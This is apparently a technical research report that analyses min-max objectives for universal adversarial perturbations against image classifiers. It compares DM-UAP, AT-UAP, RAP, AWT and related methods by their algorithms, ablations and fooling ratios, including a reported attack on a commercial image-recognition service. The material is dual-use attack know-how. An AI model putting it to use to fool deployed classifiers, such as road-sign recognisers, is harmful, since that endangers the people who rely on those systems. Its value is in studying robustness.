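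In a linear model, by contrast, the best direction to move the image is the direction of the weights, whatever δ is. The inner step can therefore leave out δ without changing the move. However, moving the image has no effect on the attack, because the best δ depends only on the signs of the weights. AT-UAP can change δ only because real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at a moved image differs from the gradient at the original. Nonlinearity also means that the best move for x can differ from the best move for x + δ.

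### The cost to the original model

In the table, every improvement against nearby models comes with a worse result on the original model. The trade-off is particularly poor with θ = (2, −0.8). The maximin δ lowers the responding model's best score by 0.08, from 1.38 to 1.30, but raises the original model's score by 0.67, from −0.20 to 0.47. The ordinary δ changed the original model's label, but the maximin δ fails to do so.

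Engineers and operations researchers call this loss the price of robustness, a term that *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) traces to Bertsimas and Sim. It is the performance a solution loses in the expected scenario because it must also handle all the others. For a UAP attack, the expected scenario is the surrogate with its trained weights, which is also the model used to measure the white-box fooling ratio.

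Robustness can require only a small sacrifice in performance. In a survey, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) compare ways of dividing money among ten assets, using 300 past market returns. If those returns described the future exactly, a precise but slow method reduced the probability of a loss by at most 2 to 3% compared with three robust methods, and in several cases two of them did almost as well as the precise one. When the researchers altered each return at random by up to 2%, one of the robust methods beat the precise one every time. The third robust method was more cautious. It performed worse than the other two under the original returns, but its results hardly changed under the altered ones.

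A larger neighbourhood generally weakens the attack on the original model more, and the example uses a very large one. Its radius of 1 is nearly half the length of θ, whereas adversarial weight perturbation worked well with changes of 0.5%. With ρ = 0.5 and θ = (2, −0.5), neither kind of opponent would alter the best δ. In this linear model, a small neighbourhood affects only the entries of δ that depend on weights close to zero, because a small move can reverse the sign of those weights. These entries contribute little to the attack on the original model, so changing them weakens it only slightly.

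The example has a single image, so it can show how moving the weights makes δ weaker against the original model, but not whether it helps on new images. With many images, too, no δ can give the original model a higher average loss on the training set than the exact solution of the fixed objective. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that DM-UAP improves results on unseen images as well as on other models. If moving the weights and images helps against the original model, either the resulting δ generalizes better to new images or SPGD had stopped well short of the best solution to its own problem. Only the first explanation supports the argument for training against a neighbourhood.

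Whether moving the weights improves transfer depends on how the target differs from the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate has weights (2, −0.5) and the target has weights (2, +0.5). The ordinary δ leaves the target with a score of 1.75, while the δ computed with moved weights lowers it to 1.25. If the target's second weight is also −0.5, the ordinary δ is better, leaving a score of 0.25 rather than 0.75. Moving the weights helps when other models differ from the surrogate in the same places as models with nearby weights do.

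## Objectives in which the opponent responds to the perturbation

The opponents in AT-UAP and DM-UAP choose their moves independently of δ. In four other published attacks, the opponent updates its move in response to the current perturbation. Depending on the attack, it changes the image, tunes the surrogate's weights, trains a classifier against the attack or reweights the images. Only the reweighting method has published results for perturbations shared by several images. The other three compute a separate perturbation for each image, so a tester would have to adapt them to compute a shared one.

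### Why the order of moves matters

Once the opponent responds, the result can depend on who commits first. Write L(δ, θ′) for the average loss when the attacker plays δ and the opponent plays the weights θ′. Then

max over δ of min over θ′ of L(δ, θ′) ≤ min over θ′ of max over δ of L(δ, θ′)

The attacker commits first on the left side of the inequality, and the opponent commits first on the right. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) lists this inequality among the basic properties of the game between attacker and defender. For any δ and θ′, the lowest loss the opponent can reach against δ is at most L(δ, θ′), and the highest loss the attacker can reach against θ′ is at least L(δ, θ′). So the loss an attacker can guarantee by going first is no greater than the loss an opponent must accept by going first.

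If both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets, the two sides are equal when the loss is concave in δ and convex in θ′. The two-pixel example met these conditions because its loss was linear in both. The loss of a deep network is neither concave in δ nor convex in θ′, and failing one of these conditions can be enough to make the order of play matter. Suppose δ and θ′ are single numbers between −1 and 1, and the loss is (δ − θ′)². If the attacker commits first, the opponent picks the same number and the loss is 0. If the opponent commits first, its best choice is 0, the attacker answers with 1 or −1, and the loss is 1.

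Small gradient steps can also stop at a point that is bad for the attacker. If this game starts at δ = 0.2 and θ′ = 0, the attacker's steps increase δ and the opponent's steps make θ′ follow it. Both end at 1, where the loss and its gradient are zero. The attacker could raise the loss to 4 by moving δ directly to −1, but small gradient steps won't take it there.

Hamm and Mehra observed a similar cycle of attack and retraining on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They attacked a small network by perturbing each image with a single gradient step, retrained the network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and repeated the process for 80 rounds. With a budget of 0.2 on a pixel scale of −1 to 1, the first attack raised the error rate to 93.3%. Retraining cut it to 1.1%, but a new attack on the retrained network raised it to 81.6%. A second retraining protected the network against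 the new attack but made it vulnerable to the old one again, with an error rate of 90.4%.

They also compared two ways of training a classifier against a small network that generates attacks, using either an algorithm designed to find the minimax defence or plain alternating gradient steps. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, the classifier's error under a newly trained attack network was 36.4% with the minimax algorithm and 89.7% with alternating steps. The two methods performed similarly on MNIST at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and on CIFAR-10.

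### Moving the image to undo the attack

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, start from a common explanation of poor transfer. An attack may settle on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss, and a slightly different model may have no peak there. Their method, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), looks for a broad high region instead. The opponent adds its own pattern n to the attacked image to bring the loss back down:

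max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of min over ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ of L(f(x + η + n; θ), y)

Here η is the perturbation for the single image x. Each update of η has three steps.

1. Start n at zero and take six or eight sign steps of 2 grey levels, each lowering the loss on the correct label at x + η + n.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the resulting image, move η one sign step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the budget.
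3. Discard n.

The attack is still weak in the early updates, and the opponent only slows it down, so a late-start version leaves n out for the first 100 of 400 updates.

Qin and colleagues set ε to 16 grey levels and εₙ to 12 or 16. When εₙ is 16, the opponent can choose n = −η and restore the clean image exactly. No attack can then guarantee a higher loss across the neighbourhood than that of the clean image, so the exact maximin value gives no useful guarantee. The method can still help by making the optimisation harder than the final attack, because the attacker submits x + η without n. Larger values of εₙ generally improved transfer.

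The main test used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding RAP to a basic iterative attack raised its success rate from 79.2% to 91.5% on DenseNet-121 and from 34.6% to 57.0% on Inception-v3. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, RAP barely changed the same attack's success rate on ResNet-50, which went from 53.7% to 53.0%. Qin and colleagues also attacked Google's commercial image-recognition service, trying to make it return a chosen label. That label was among the ten returned for 342 of 500 images with late-start RAP and for 232 without it. All the attacks ran for 400 updates, but each update with RAP needs seven or nine gradient calculations, compared with one for the basic attack.

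For a universal version, the attacker would replace η with a shared δ and give each image its own nᵢ. This is essentially the objective that Li and colleagues state for AT-UAP but don't solve. In code, the main change to AT-UAP would be computing the image updates from the gradient at xᵢ + δ instead of at xᵢ. The limit on nᵢ, εₙ, would also need to be chosen carefully. AT-UAP's limit per pixel value is over a thousand times smaller than RAP's. With the usual UAP budget of 10, any εₙ of 10 or more would let the opponent cancel δ completely.

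### Tuning the surrogate on the attacked image

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, leave the image alone and adjust the surrogate's weights. Their method is called AWT, and its loss for the weights is

L(f(x + η; θ), y) + L(f(x; θ), y)

The first term is the loss on the current adversarial example, and the second keeps the surrogate accurate on the clean image. The weight update lowers this sum, which trains the surrogate to resist the current attack. DM-UAP's weight update, by contrast, lowers the loss on clean images only.

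Chen and colleagues describe their aim as smoothing the model, but the algorithm first moves the weights in the opposite direction. Each update goes as follows.

1. Take a small step, with a rate of 0.005, that raises the loss above, and compute the gradient at the new weights.
2. Return to the previous weights and move them against that gradient with a rate of 0.002. Because the gradient comes from a point where the loss is higher, this favours weights around which the loss stays low.
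3. Update η on the tuned surrogate.

The weight changes accumulate over the ten updates for an image, and the algorithm then restores the original weights. It sets no radius ρ, so only the small step size and the small number of updates limit how much the weights change.

AWT also averages gradients from 20 random points around the current image, a technique from earlier attacks. The fairest comparison is therefore with PGN, which samples similarly but keeps the weights fixed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, AWT fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 59.0% of images and PGN fooled it on 49.2%. The gap was smaller on the convolutional network Inception-v4 (77.0% against 73.2%), and with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the gap on Inception-v4 nearly disappeared (82.4% against 82.1%). Chen and colleagues also added weight tuning to four attacks that transform the image, again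 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. This raised success on ViT-B/16 by 3.2 to 5.6 percentage points for three of them and by 13 points for the fourth, which averages over rescaled copies of the image.

The same experiments cast doubt on RAP. In Chen and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RAP fooled Inception-v3 on 30.8% of images, slightly less than the 32.8% for a plain momentum attack. For the same surrogate and target, Qin and colleagues found that adding RAP to a momentum attack raised success from 50.3% to 75.9%. Chen and colleagues list the same 400 updates for RAP as Qin and colleagues, and only ten for the momentum attack, so a shortened run doesn't seem to explain the difference. RAP's large gains need replication until someone explains it.

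Chen and colleagues note that every update needs two extra gradient calculations for the weights, and that every image needs its own tuned surrogate. A universal version could use one surrogate for all the images that share δ. The attacker would then alternate between updating the weights to lower the loss and updating δ to raise it. Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training does much the same, except that the defender keeps the network, whereas the attacker here would keep δ. The attacker would also need to limit how far the weights can move, which AWT does not do, because over the 800 updates of a typical SPGD run the surrogate could become a robust network quite unlike the one under test. Keeping the weights within a fixed radius of their original values, or regularly resetting them to those values, would prevent this.

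### Playing against a whole class of classifiers

A neighbourhood around one set of weights leaves out most of the models that a target could be. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, let the opponent choose any classifier from a hypothesis class F, such as all networks with a given architecture. The attacker trains a generator g, which takes an image x, its label y and some random numbers z and produces an altered image within the budget. The two play

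max over g of min over f in F of E[L(f(g(x, y, z)), y)] + λ E[L(f(x), y)]

The first average is the classifier's loss on the generated images. The second, taken over a reference set of clean images, keeps the classifier close to one that someone might deploy. Bose and colleagues found that the strongest attacks required a positive λ.

They prove that the order of play makes no difference under four assumptions:

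- The loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is.
- The distance that defines the budget is convex.
- The generator can be any measurable function that stays within the budget.
- The class F is convex, so averaging the outputs of two classifiers in F gives another classifier in F.

The game then has an equilibrium. When λ = 0, the equilibrium generator causes an average loss of at least the equilibrium loss against each classifier in F. The attacker needs no access to the target to get this guarantee.

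The theorem holds because the generator takes a random input. In the game with loss (δ − θ′)², an attacker who commits to a fixed number can guarantee a loss of only 0. An attacker who commits to choosing between 1 and −1 by coin toss gets an average loss of 1 + θ′², which is at least 1, and this closes the gap between the two orders. The theorem doesn't cover a UAP because a UAP is one fixed pattern. A tester could recover some of the benefit of randomization by computing several UAPs and drawing one at random for each image.

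Bose and colleagues do not prove the theorem for neural networks, which break the last assumption because averaging two networks' outputs doesn't usually give a network of the same architecture. They also leave open whether gradient training reaches the equilibrium. A broad class F weakens the guarantee, since the opponent has more classifiers to choose from. If F contained every possible function and images with different labels were always more than 2ε apart, some classifier would label every attacked image correctly and the guaranteed loss would be essentially zero.

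In the simpler case of two classes, linear classifiers and a logistic loss, the optimal generator needs no randomness as long as the equilibrium classifier has no zero weights. It adds one fixed pattern to every image of one class and the negative of that pattern to every image of the other, so each class has its own universal perturbation.

In the experiments, the generator and classifier were neural networks trained together by gradient steps. The budget was 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST and about 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. In the first test, the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its training images. The generator fooled MNIST networks 89.5% of the time, which matched the best existing attack. It fooled CIFAR-10 networks 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the next best attack.

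The generator's advantage was much larger across architectures. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-16 as the source, it caused 96.1% errors on ResNet-18 and 85.2% on a wide residual network, compared with 64.5% and 58.8% for the best competing attack. Adversarial training still gave good protection. On a publicly available CIFAR-10 network trained that way, the generator raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%, while the best competitor raised it to 17.2%. Bose and colleagues left scaling to ImageNet, where most UAP results are reported, as an open problem.

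### Putting weight on the hardest images

An average loss can look good while δ fails completely on some images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, give the opponent control over how much each image counts. Let Lᵢ(δ) be the loss on image i with δ added, for K images. In this report's signs, which are the reverse of theirs, the objective is

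max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of min over w in P of Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(δ) + (γ/2) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

P is the probability simplex, the set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. These domain weights apply to the images and are separate from the network's weights θ. With γ = 0, the opponent puts all its weight on the image with the lowest loss, which is the one δ is furthest from fooling. That choice can jump from image to image between updates and make training unstable. The second term penalizes uneven weights, and a very large γ brings back the ordinary average. For two images with losses of 1 and 3 and γ = 4, the opponent assigns weights of 0.75 and 0.25, respectively. With the same γ, the image with the lower loss gets all the weight once the losses differ by 4 or more.

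The algorithm alternates between the players.

1. Hold w fixed and take one gradient step of size α in δ that raises the weighted loss. Clip δ to the budget.
2. Hold δ fixed and replace each wᵢ with wᵢ − β(Lᵢ(δ) + γ(wᵢ − 1/K)), where β is a step size.
3. Return w to the simplex by subtracting the same number from every entry and setting any negative results to zero. A simple numerical search finds the number that makes the weights add up to 1.

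Almost all the computing time goes into the gradient for δ, so the opponent costs very little.

Wang and colleagues show that the algorithm converges to a first-order stationary point, where neither player can improve by a small step, at a rate of O(1/T) for T updates. The result requires a convex, closed and bounded set of permitted perturbations, and the gradient of each image's loss must change by at most C times the change in δ. It also requires γ > 0, α ≤ 1/C and β < 1/γ. ReLU networks don't strictly meet the gradient condition because their gradients jump at some points. A stationary point may also be far from the best δ.

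For universal perturbations, Wang and colleagues divided 10,000 test images into groups of K and computed one δ per group in 20 updates. They compared the min-max method with ordinary averaging by the share of individual images fooled and the share of groups in which δ fooled every image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for groups of 5 and 10.

| Network | K | Images fooled, average | Images fooled, min-max | Whole groups fooled, average | Whole groups fooled, min-max |
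|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNNs | 5 | 82.76% | 85.02% | 40.20% | 55.74% |
| LeNetV2 | 5 | 88.28% | 91.21% | 55.00% | 63.55% |
| VGG16 | 5 | 88.74% | 88.97% | 55.20% | 63.30% |
| GoogLeNet | 5 | 71.82% | 71.20% | 19.60% | 33.70% |
| All-CNNs | 10 | 71.22% | 65.64% | 4.50% | 11.80% |
| LeNetV2 | 10 | 72.02% | 82.85% | 8.90% | 25.10% |
| VGG16 | 10 | 85.86% | 79.07% | 22.40% | 30.80% |
| GoogLeNet | 10 | 59.01% | 45.46% | 0.40% | 2.40% |

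The min-max method fooled more whole groups in every case. For groups of five on CIFAR-10, the mean gain was 11.6 percentage points and the mean relative improvement was 35.21%. Wang and colleagues use the relative figure to summarize the gain on CIFAR-10.

With groups of ten, the min-max method fooled fewer individual images than averaging did on three of the four networks. On VGG16, averaging fooled 85.86% of images. If δ fooled each image independently at that rate, it would fool all ten images in a group about 22% of the time, which is almost exactly what averaging achieved. The same calculation predicts about 10% for the min-max method, but it fooled 30.8% of groups, so its successes are concentrated in groups that δ can fool completely. In the other groups, images that are hard to fool take weight away from images that δ could have fooled.

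This is a serious problem for an ordinary UAP, which has to cover thousands of images. Some will resist any pattern within the budget, and a strict worst-case objective would concentrate on those, though a larger γ would help. The experiments also scored each δ on the same images used to compute it, so they don't show whether the weighting helps on new ones.

The weights can also apply to models. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, the published version of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' paper, tests attacks that perturb a single image to fool four known MNIST networks at once. Equal weights achieved this for 48.17% of images, and the min-max method for 90.16%. Capping each model's loss, much as Shafahi and colleagues capped each image's loss, reached 71.54%. Fixing the weights in advance at their averages from the min-max runs reached 77.84%, so adjusting them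 during the attack accounts for part of the gain.

### Choosing an opponent for a test

A tester who has the exact weights of a fixed, deployed model has little reason to perturb them, since doing so may weaken δ against that model. Perturbing the images, as RAP does, is more relevant here, especially if the system compresses or resizes its inputs before classifying them.

If a model's owner retrains it regularly, the objective should include weight tuning on images that contain δ. AWT's small steps approximate a light update at most, and Hamm and Mehra's first round shows that retraining on a known attack can thoroughly defeat it. A tester should therefore score the old δ on the retrained model and also compute a new δ, because a low score for the old one is weak evidence that the retrained model is robust.

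When the target model is unknown, Bose and colleagues' game fits the problem best in theory, but it lacks results at ImageNet scale. It is more practical to collect several plausible models and use domain weights to emphasise whichever is hardest to fool. The perturbation then has to work on real models, including ones with different architectures.

Domain weights over images suit a test in which every image matters, such as a small set of road signs that a vehicle must always recognize. The tester should report both the fooling ratio and the share of sets in which the perturbation fools the model on every image, since the method can raise one while lowering the other.

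## The inner step: moving the model first, then the images

DM-UAP's inner step does not use δ, yet it takes up most of the computation. For every update of δ, the algorithm calculates 21 gradients: ten to move the weights, ten to move the images and one to update δ. AT-UAP, which moves only the images, needs eleven, and SPGD needs one.

### Ten steps on the weights

Each minibatch starts again from the surrogate's trained weights, so no change carries over from the previous one. Let ρₜ be the weight radius during the t-th pass through the training images (it grows from pass to pass), and let K_m = 10 be the number of steps. Starting from θ₀ = θ, each step is

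θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − (ρₜ/K_m) · gₖ/‖gₖ‖

Here gₖ is the gradient of the average loss on the clean minibatch with respect to the weights at θₖ, and ‖gₖ‖ is its Euclidean length. Dividing the gradient by its length keeps only its direction, so every step has length ρₜ/10 however steep the loss is.

PGD normally checks after each step whether it has left the permitted region, and pulls the result back if so. The weight steps don't need this. By the triangle inequality, the straight-line distance between two points is never more than the length of a path between them:

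‖θ₁₀ − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ + ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + … + ‖θ₁₀ − θ₉‖ = 10 · ρₜ/10 = ρₜ

The two sides are equal only if all ten steps point the same way. If the steps were all perpendicular to each other, the weights would end up ρₜ/√10 from the start, about a third of the radius. So ρ is an upper limit on how far the weights end up from the start, and the actual distance depends on how much the gradient changes direction between steps. Anyone comparing two networks at the same ρ should also record that distance.

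Because each step is normalised to a fixed length, the weights move by the full ρₜ/10 even when the model already fits a minibatch almost perfectly and the gradient is small. In ordinary gradient descent, the steps would shrink with the gradient near a minimum.

### Ten steps on the images

The images then move on the model with its new weights, θ* = θ₁₀. With K_d = 10 steps and an image radius of rₜ, each step for an image x is

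xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ − 1.25 · (rₜ/K_d) · hₖ/‖hₖ‖)

where hₖ is the gradient of that image's loss with respect to its pixel values. P is a projection: if the image is now more than rₜ from the original, P shrinks the displacement to length rₜ and keeps its direction.

The projection is necessary because ten of these steps add up to 1.25 rₜ. An image that moves in a straight line reaches the edge of its neighbourhood after eight steps, and the projection keeps it there for the last two. The extra length helps images whose paths bend, which would otherwise stop well short of the edge.

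The algorithm then adds δ to the moved images, calculates the gradient for δ on the moved model, updates δ and discards both moves.

### One model for each minibatch

All 125 images in a minibatch share one set of moved weights. Giving each image its own set would take far more memory. VGG16 has 138 million weights, which take about 0.55 gigabytes at the usual precision, so 125 copies alone would fill 69 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues' DM-UAP run on VGG16 used about 20 gigabytes in total. An attacker could save memory by processing the images one at a time, but would lose the speed of passing many images through the same weights together.

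Separate models would probably be poor opponents too. The easiest way to lower the loss on one image is to make its label more likely for every input, for example by raising that label's bias in the last layer. The model would then be harder to fool on that image without having learned anything about its contents. In a minibatch of 125 images from 1,000 classes, most labels appear only once, so favouring one label raises the loss on nearly all the other images. The shared weights therefore have to change in ways that help on many images.

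Equation 5 uses a single set of moved weights for the entire training set. With 10,000 images, following it exactly would make each weight step 80 times as expensive. Using minibatches also changes the problem. Let L_b(θ′) be the average clean loss on minibatch b, and leave the image moves aside for simplicity. Then

average over b of [min over θ′ of L_b(θ′)] ≤ min over θ′ of [average over b of L_b(θ′)]

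The left side lets each minibatch use its own best weights, while the right side makes all minibatches share one set. If both problems were solved exactly, the minibatch version would therefore give a clean loss no higher than that of equation 5.

The number of models may be the more important difference. Equation 5 trains δ against one moved model, which could have its own peculiarities, just as the original does. DM-UAP trains δ against 80 moved models in each pass through 10,000 images, or 1,600 over 20 passes. That variety could improve generalization even if no single moved model were especially hard to fool. Zhang and colleagues' ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, don't include a version with one moved model for the whole training set, so they can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of using models that are harder to fool.

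### Why the weights move first

DM-UAP makes only one pass at the joint problem in equation 5. It first fits the weights to the clean images, then fits the images to those weights, and does not refit the weights afterward.

Zhang and colleagues chose this order because they expected that fitting the weights to altered images could make the model a poor stand-in for a real classifier. An image altered to lower its loss exaggerates the patterns the network associates with its label, including brittle ones that a person wouldn't notice. Weights fitted to such images may come to depend more on those patterns and less on what ordinary photographs contain.

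They tested the order in the white-box setting on five networks, using 500 training images.

| Order of the inner steps | Fooling ratio compared with no inner steps |
|---|---|
| Ten on the weights, then ten on the images (DM-UAP) | Consistently higher |
| Ten on the images, then ten on the weights | Sometimes higher |
| Single steps on each in turn, 20 times | Consistently lower |

The chart of these results has no printed values, so it supports this ranking but not exact margins.

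The failure of the alternating version is the most informative result, because alternating ought to solve the joint problem well. It does in the two-pixel classifier with weights of (2, −0.5) and an image of (1, 1), where each can move by up to 0.5. The score starts at 1.5. Moving the weights first and then the image, as DM-UAP does, raises it to 3.386, slightly less than the 3.394 from the opposite order. Repeated alternation finds the best joint move, which raises it to 3.407. Either single pass achieves about 99% of the possible increase.

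A deep network is far more complicated, but alternation still lets the model and image updates respond to each other, which a single pass can't do. Yet alternation produced a weaker δ than training with no opponent. If DM-UAP worked simply because it found low-loss weights and images, alternation should have done about as well. A low clean loss is evidently not enough to make a useful opponent, and how the weights reached it matters.

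The result only partly supports the view that the weights should be fitted to clean images, though Zhang and colleagues take it as confirmation. When the images move first, all ten weight steps use fully altered images. When the moves alternate, the early weight steps use images that have hardly changed, so alternating should damage the model less, yet it did worse. The two moves may reinforce each other, with each weight step strengthening the patterns that the next image step exaggerates.

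Fixed-length steps could also explain the difference between the orders. Once the images have moved, the model fits them very well, and with a loss such as cross-entropy the gradient for the weights becomes small. A few hard-to-fit images may then determine its direction, but normalisation would still move the weights the full step length in this much less meaningful direction. An experimenter could test this by letting the steps shrink with the gradient. If the other two orders then did as well as moving the model first, the step rule would have caused the difference, rather than the altered images.

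### How far the weights move

The default weight radius is ρ = 1. A move of that length changes VGG16's 138 million weights by a root mean square of about 0.00009. The change is uneven because the gradient is much larger for some weights than for others.

Such a small move can still have a noticeable effect because it follows the gradient. For a short move, the loss falls by roughly the length of the move times the length of the gradient. In 138 million dimensions, a random move of the same length is almost perpendicular to the gradient. It typically changes the loss by only about 1/11,700 as much, since the square root of 138 million is roughly 11,700.

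The same ρ allows a larger average change per weight in a network with fewer weights. GoogLeNet has about 6.6 million weights, so ρ = 1 allows an average change of 0.0004, more than four times as much as on VGG16. DM-UAP also beats SGA by the widest margin on GoogLeNet in the white-box setting with 10,000 images. That could easily be a coincidence, but it is a reason to try scaling ρ to the network, as adversarial weight perturbation does layer by layer.

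Zhang and colleagues tested maximum radii of 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16, with and without the image step. Moving both weights and images worked better than moving the weights alone at every radius, and the best ρ differed between the two versions. Their default is the smallest value they tried, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller radius would work as well, or at what point the weight step stops making a difference.

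Every fooling ratio in these charts is in the high eighties or the nineties, even for the baseline, which moves neither weights nor images. That is surprisingly high for attacks computed from 500 images, the number Zhang and colleagues give for their ablations. In their main comparison, SPGD with 500 images reached 89.20% on AlexNet, but only between 18.87% and 73.10% on the other four networks.

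The DM-UAP paper doesn't name the surrogate used in the radius tests. If it was AlexNet, the tests cover the network with the least room for improvement. If it was another network, the version without inner steps was much stronger than SPGD, perhaps because it kept DM-UAP's rule for updating δ. In that case, the inner steps would explain less of DM-UAP's lead over SPGD than the main comparison suggests.

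### How far the images move

The default image radius is r = 32, but how large a change this allows depends on the scale of the pixel values. The table is based on a move of length 32 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image. "Normalised" means the common practice of subtracting each colour's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on a scale of 0 to 1.

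| Scale of the pixel values | Average change per value, in grey levels | Length compared with a δ at its limit of 10 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 21 | 2.1 times as long |
| Normalised | About 5 | About half as long |
| 0 to 255 | 0.08 | Less than 1% as long |

On the first scale, the inner step may change a photograph visibly, by twice as much as δ does. On the last scale, the changed photograph is practically identical to the original.

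The notation doesn't show which scale applies. Zhang and colleagues write the budget for δ as 10/255, which suggests a scale of 0 to 1. But they take their training settings from SGA, where Liu and colleagues write the same budget as 10, on a scale of 0 to 255. A program may also apply δ on one scale, then normalise the images and move them on another. The 0-to-1 reading has the most direct support, but it implies an image step about 2,000 times as long as the one AT-UAP uses with photographs. Anyone reimplementing DM-UAP has to choose a scale before using r = 32, and should report the radius in grey levels.

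The results don't rule out the larger reading of the radius, in which pixel values run from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues tested radii of 1, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 100, and the fooling ratio stayed high at all of them. On this scale, a radius of 100 would allow an average change of 66 grey levels, enough to obscure much of a photograph. The attack could still succeed, because AT-UAP also works well with training images that contain no photograph.

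As with ρ, moving both the weights and the images worked better than moving only one, and the best r depended on whether the weights also moved. Zhang and colleagues ran this test with ρ = 4 but used ρ = 1 for their main results. Because the two radii interact, the test doesn't show that r = 32 is best at ρ = 1.

### AT-UAP's image step

AT-UAP also takes ten steps on each image, but it uses the original model and adds momentum. Li and colleagues adapted the step from MI-FGSM, an attack on single images that keeps a running total of past gradients.

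1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and divide it by its length.
2. Add the result to the running total. The total doesn't fade, so the first gradient counts as much as the latest.
3. Move the image a tenth of the radius in the direction that lowers the loss according to the running total.
4. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 255.

The lengths of the ten steps add up to the radius, so the triangle inequality keeps the image inside its neighbourhood, just as it does for DM-UAP's weights. Clipping can't push the image out, because the original image already lies in the permitted range. The running total of gradients keeps the path fairly straight, so the image should end up closer to the edge of the neighbourhood than it would if each step used only its own gradient.

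The printed formulas subtract the gradient when they update the running total and then subtract the total from the image. Together, the two minus signs would raise the loss, but the stated aim is to lower it, so a working implementation has to drop one of them.

AT-UAP and DM-UAP also use different labels with photographs: AT-UAP's inner step lowers the loss on the true label, while DM-UAP's lowers the loss on the original model's prediction. If the original model misclassifies a photograph, AT-UAP's inner step therefore moves the photograph towards the correct class instead of reinforcing the mistake.

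With photographs, AT-UAP reached an average white-box fooling ratio of 94.88% over five networks, compared with 92.89% for F-UAP, an earlier method that optimises δ directly on unmodified images. Without photographs, AT-UAP averaged 87.95%, while the best earlier method that also used none averaged 73.89%. AT-UAP's ratios without photographs ranged from 96.66% on AlexNet to 73.15% on ResNet152.

The version without photographs transferred better from two of the five surrogate networks, AlexNet and VGG19, and worse from the other three. A δ computed on AlexNet without photographs fooled the other four networks on 61% of images on average, compared with 50% for one computed with photographs. The advantage was smaller for VGG19. Li and colleagues suggest that a δ trained on photographs may overfit to them.

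### Replacing the image move with noise

A method that alters its training images might work simply because the alterations add variety. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the adversarial move with Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length. The table gives averages over the five networks. The middle column shows results for AT-UAP without the consistency regularizer in its loss.

| Training images | AT-UAP | AT-UAP without regularizer | Random noise |
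|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.88% | 94.35% | 93.1% |
| No photographs | 87.95% | 86.68% | 31.8% |

Without photographs, the direction of the move is essential. A grey image gives the attacker almost no information about what the network responds to, and random noise adds nothing useful. Plain grey images did better than noise, at 45.1%. The adversarial move adds patterns that the network strongly associates with particular labels.

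The images start with random noise of up to 16 grey levels in either direction, which has a length of about 3,580. The adversarial move has a length of at most 20, or about 0.6% of that, yet the network then confidently assigns the chosen label.

Li and colleagues describe the control slightly ambiguously. They match the noise to the length "of adversarial example" and also refer to "Gaussian noise images", so the noise may have replaced the whole grey image instead of only the move. Either way, the training images would contain no patterns taken from the network, so the conclusion holds.

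With photographs, the advantage over noise is much smaller, about 1.7 percentage points if the control included the regularizer and 1.2 if it didn't. The paper doesn't specify whether it did. Without the regularizer, the advantage ranges from 2.45 points on VGG16 to about 0.3 on AlexNet and ResNet152. On ResNet152, that is close to the standard deviation of 0.29 over five runs.

This control is almost the same as making no move. A random move of length 4 barely changes any pixel value, and hardly any of it lies along the gradient, so the fooling ratio of 93.1% is close to F-UAP's 92.89%. The comparison therefore shows what the adversarial move adds to unmodified photographs, but it doesn't rule out variety as the cause, because noise this weak creates almost none. Stronger noise would test that, and so would a move of the same length that raises the loss, which would also show whether making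 the label easier to predict is what helps.

Li and colleagues also tested whether δ dominates the network's output, as their explanation predicts. They correlated the network's scores for an image containing δ with its scores for δ alone, so a value near 1 means the image underneath makes little difference. With photographs, the average over the five networks rose from 0.67 to 0.73 when they added the image move, and to 0.78 when they also added the regularizer. Without photographs, the image move alone raised the average from 0.28 to 0.65. The move appears to make δ more dominant, but with photographs the regularizer contributes about as much.

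### The missing control for the weights

Zhang and colleagues' ablations compare moving the weights with leaving them alone, but none moves the weights at random. They therefore can't show whether δ benefits from models that fit clean images better or simply from being trained on many slightly different models. The poor results of the other orders show that moving the weights in some directions can do harm, but not that DM-UAP's direction is better than a random one.

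Related methods give mixed evidence on whether random weight changes help. In adversarial weight perturbation, they brought almost no benefit, and only harmful changes improved the defence. But *LGV* (2022), which studies attacks on single images, found that random changes to a surrogate's weights improve transfer. Those experiments drew one random direction for each attack step, with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight. Adding random directions to the gradients in feature space didn't help, which suggests that the network's structure turns random weight changes into useful variation.

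More recent work on UAPs also lacks the control. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, add Gaussian noise to each update of δ and leave the surrogate's weights fixed. They aim to limit how much δ changes when one training image changes, because that limits the gap between δ's performance on known and unknown images.

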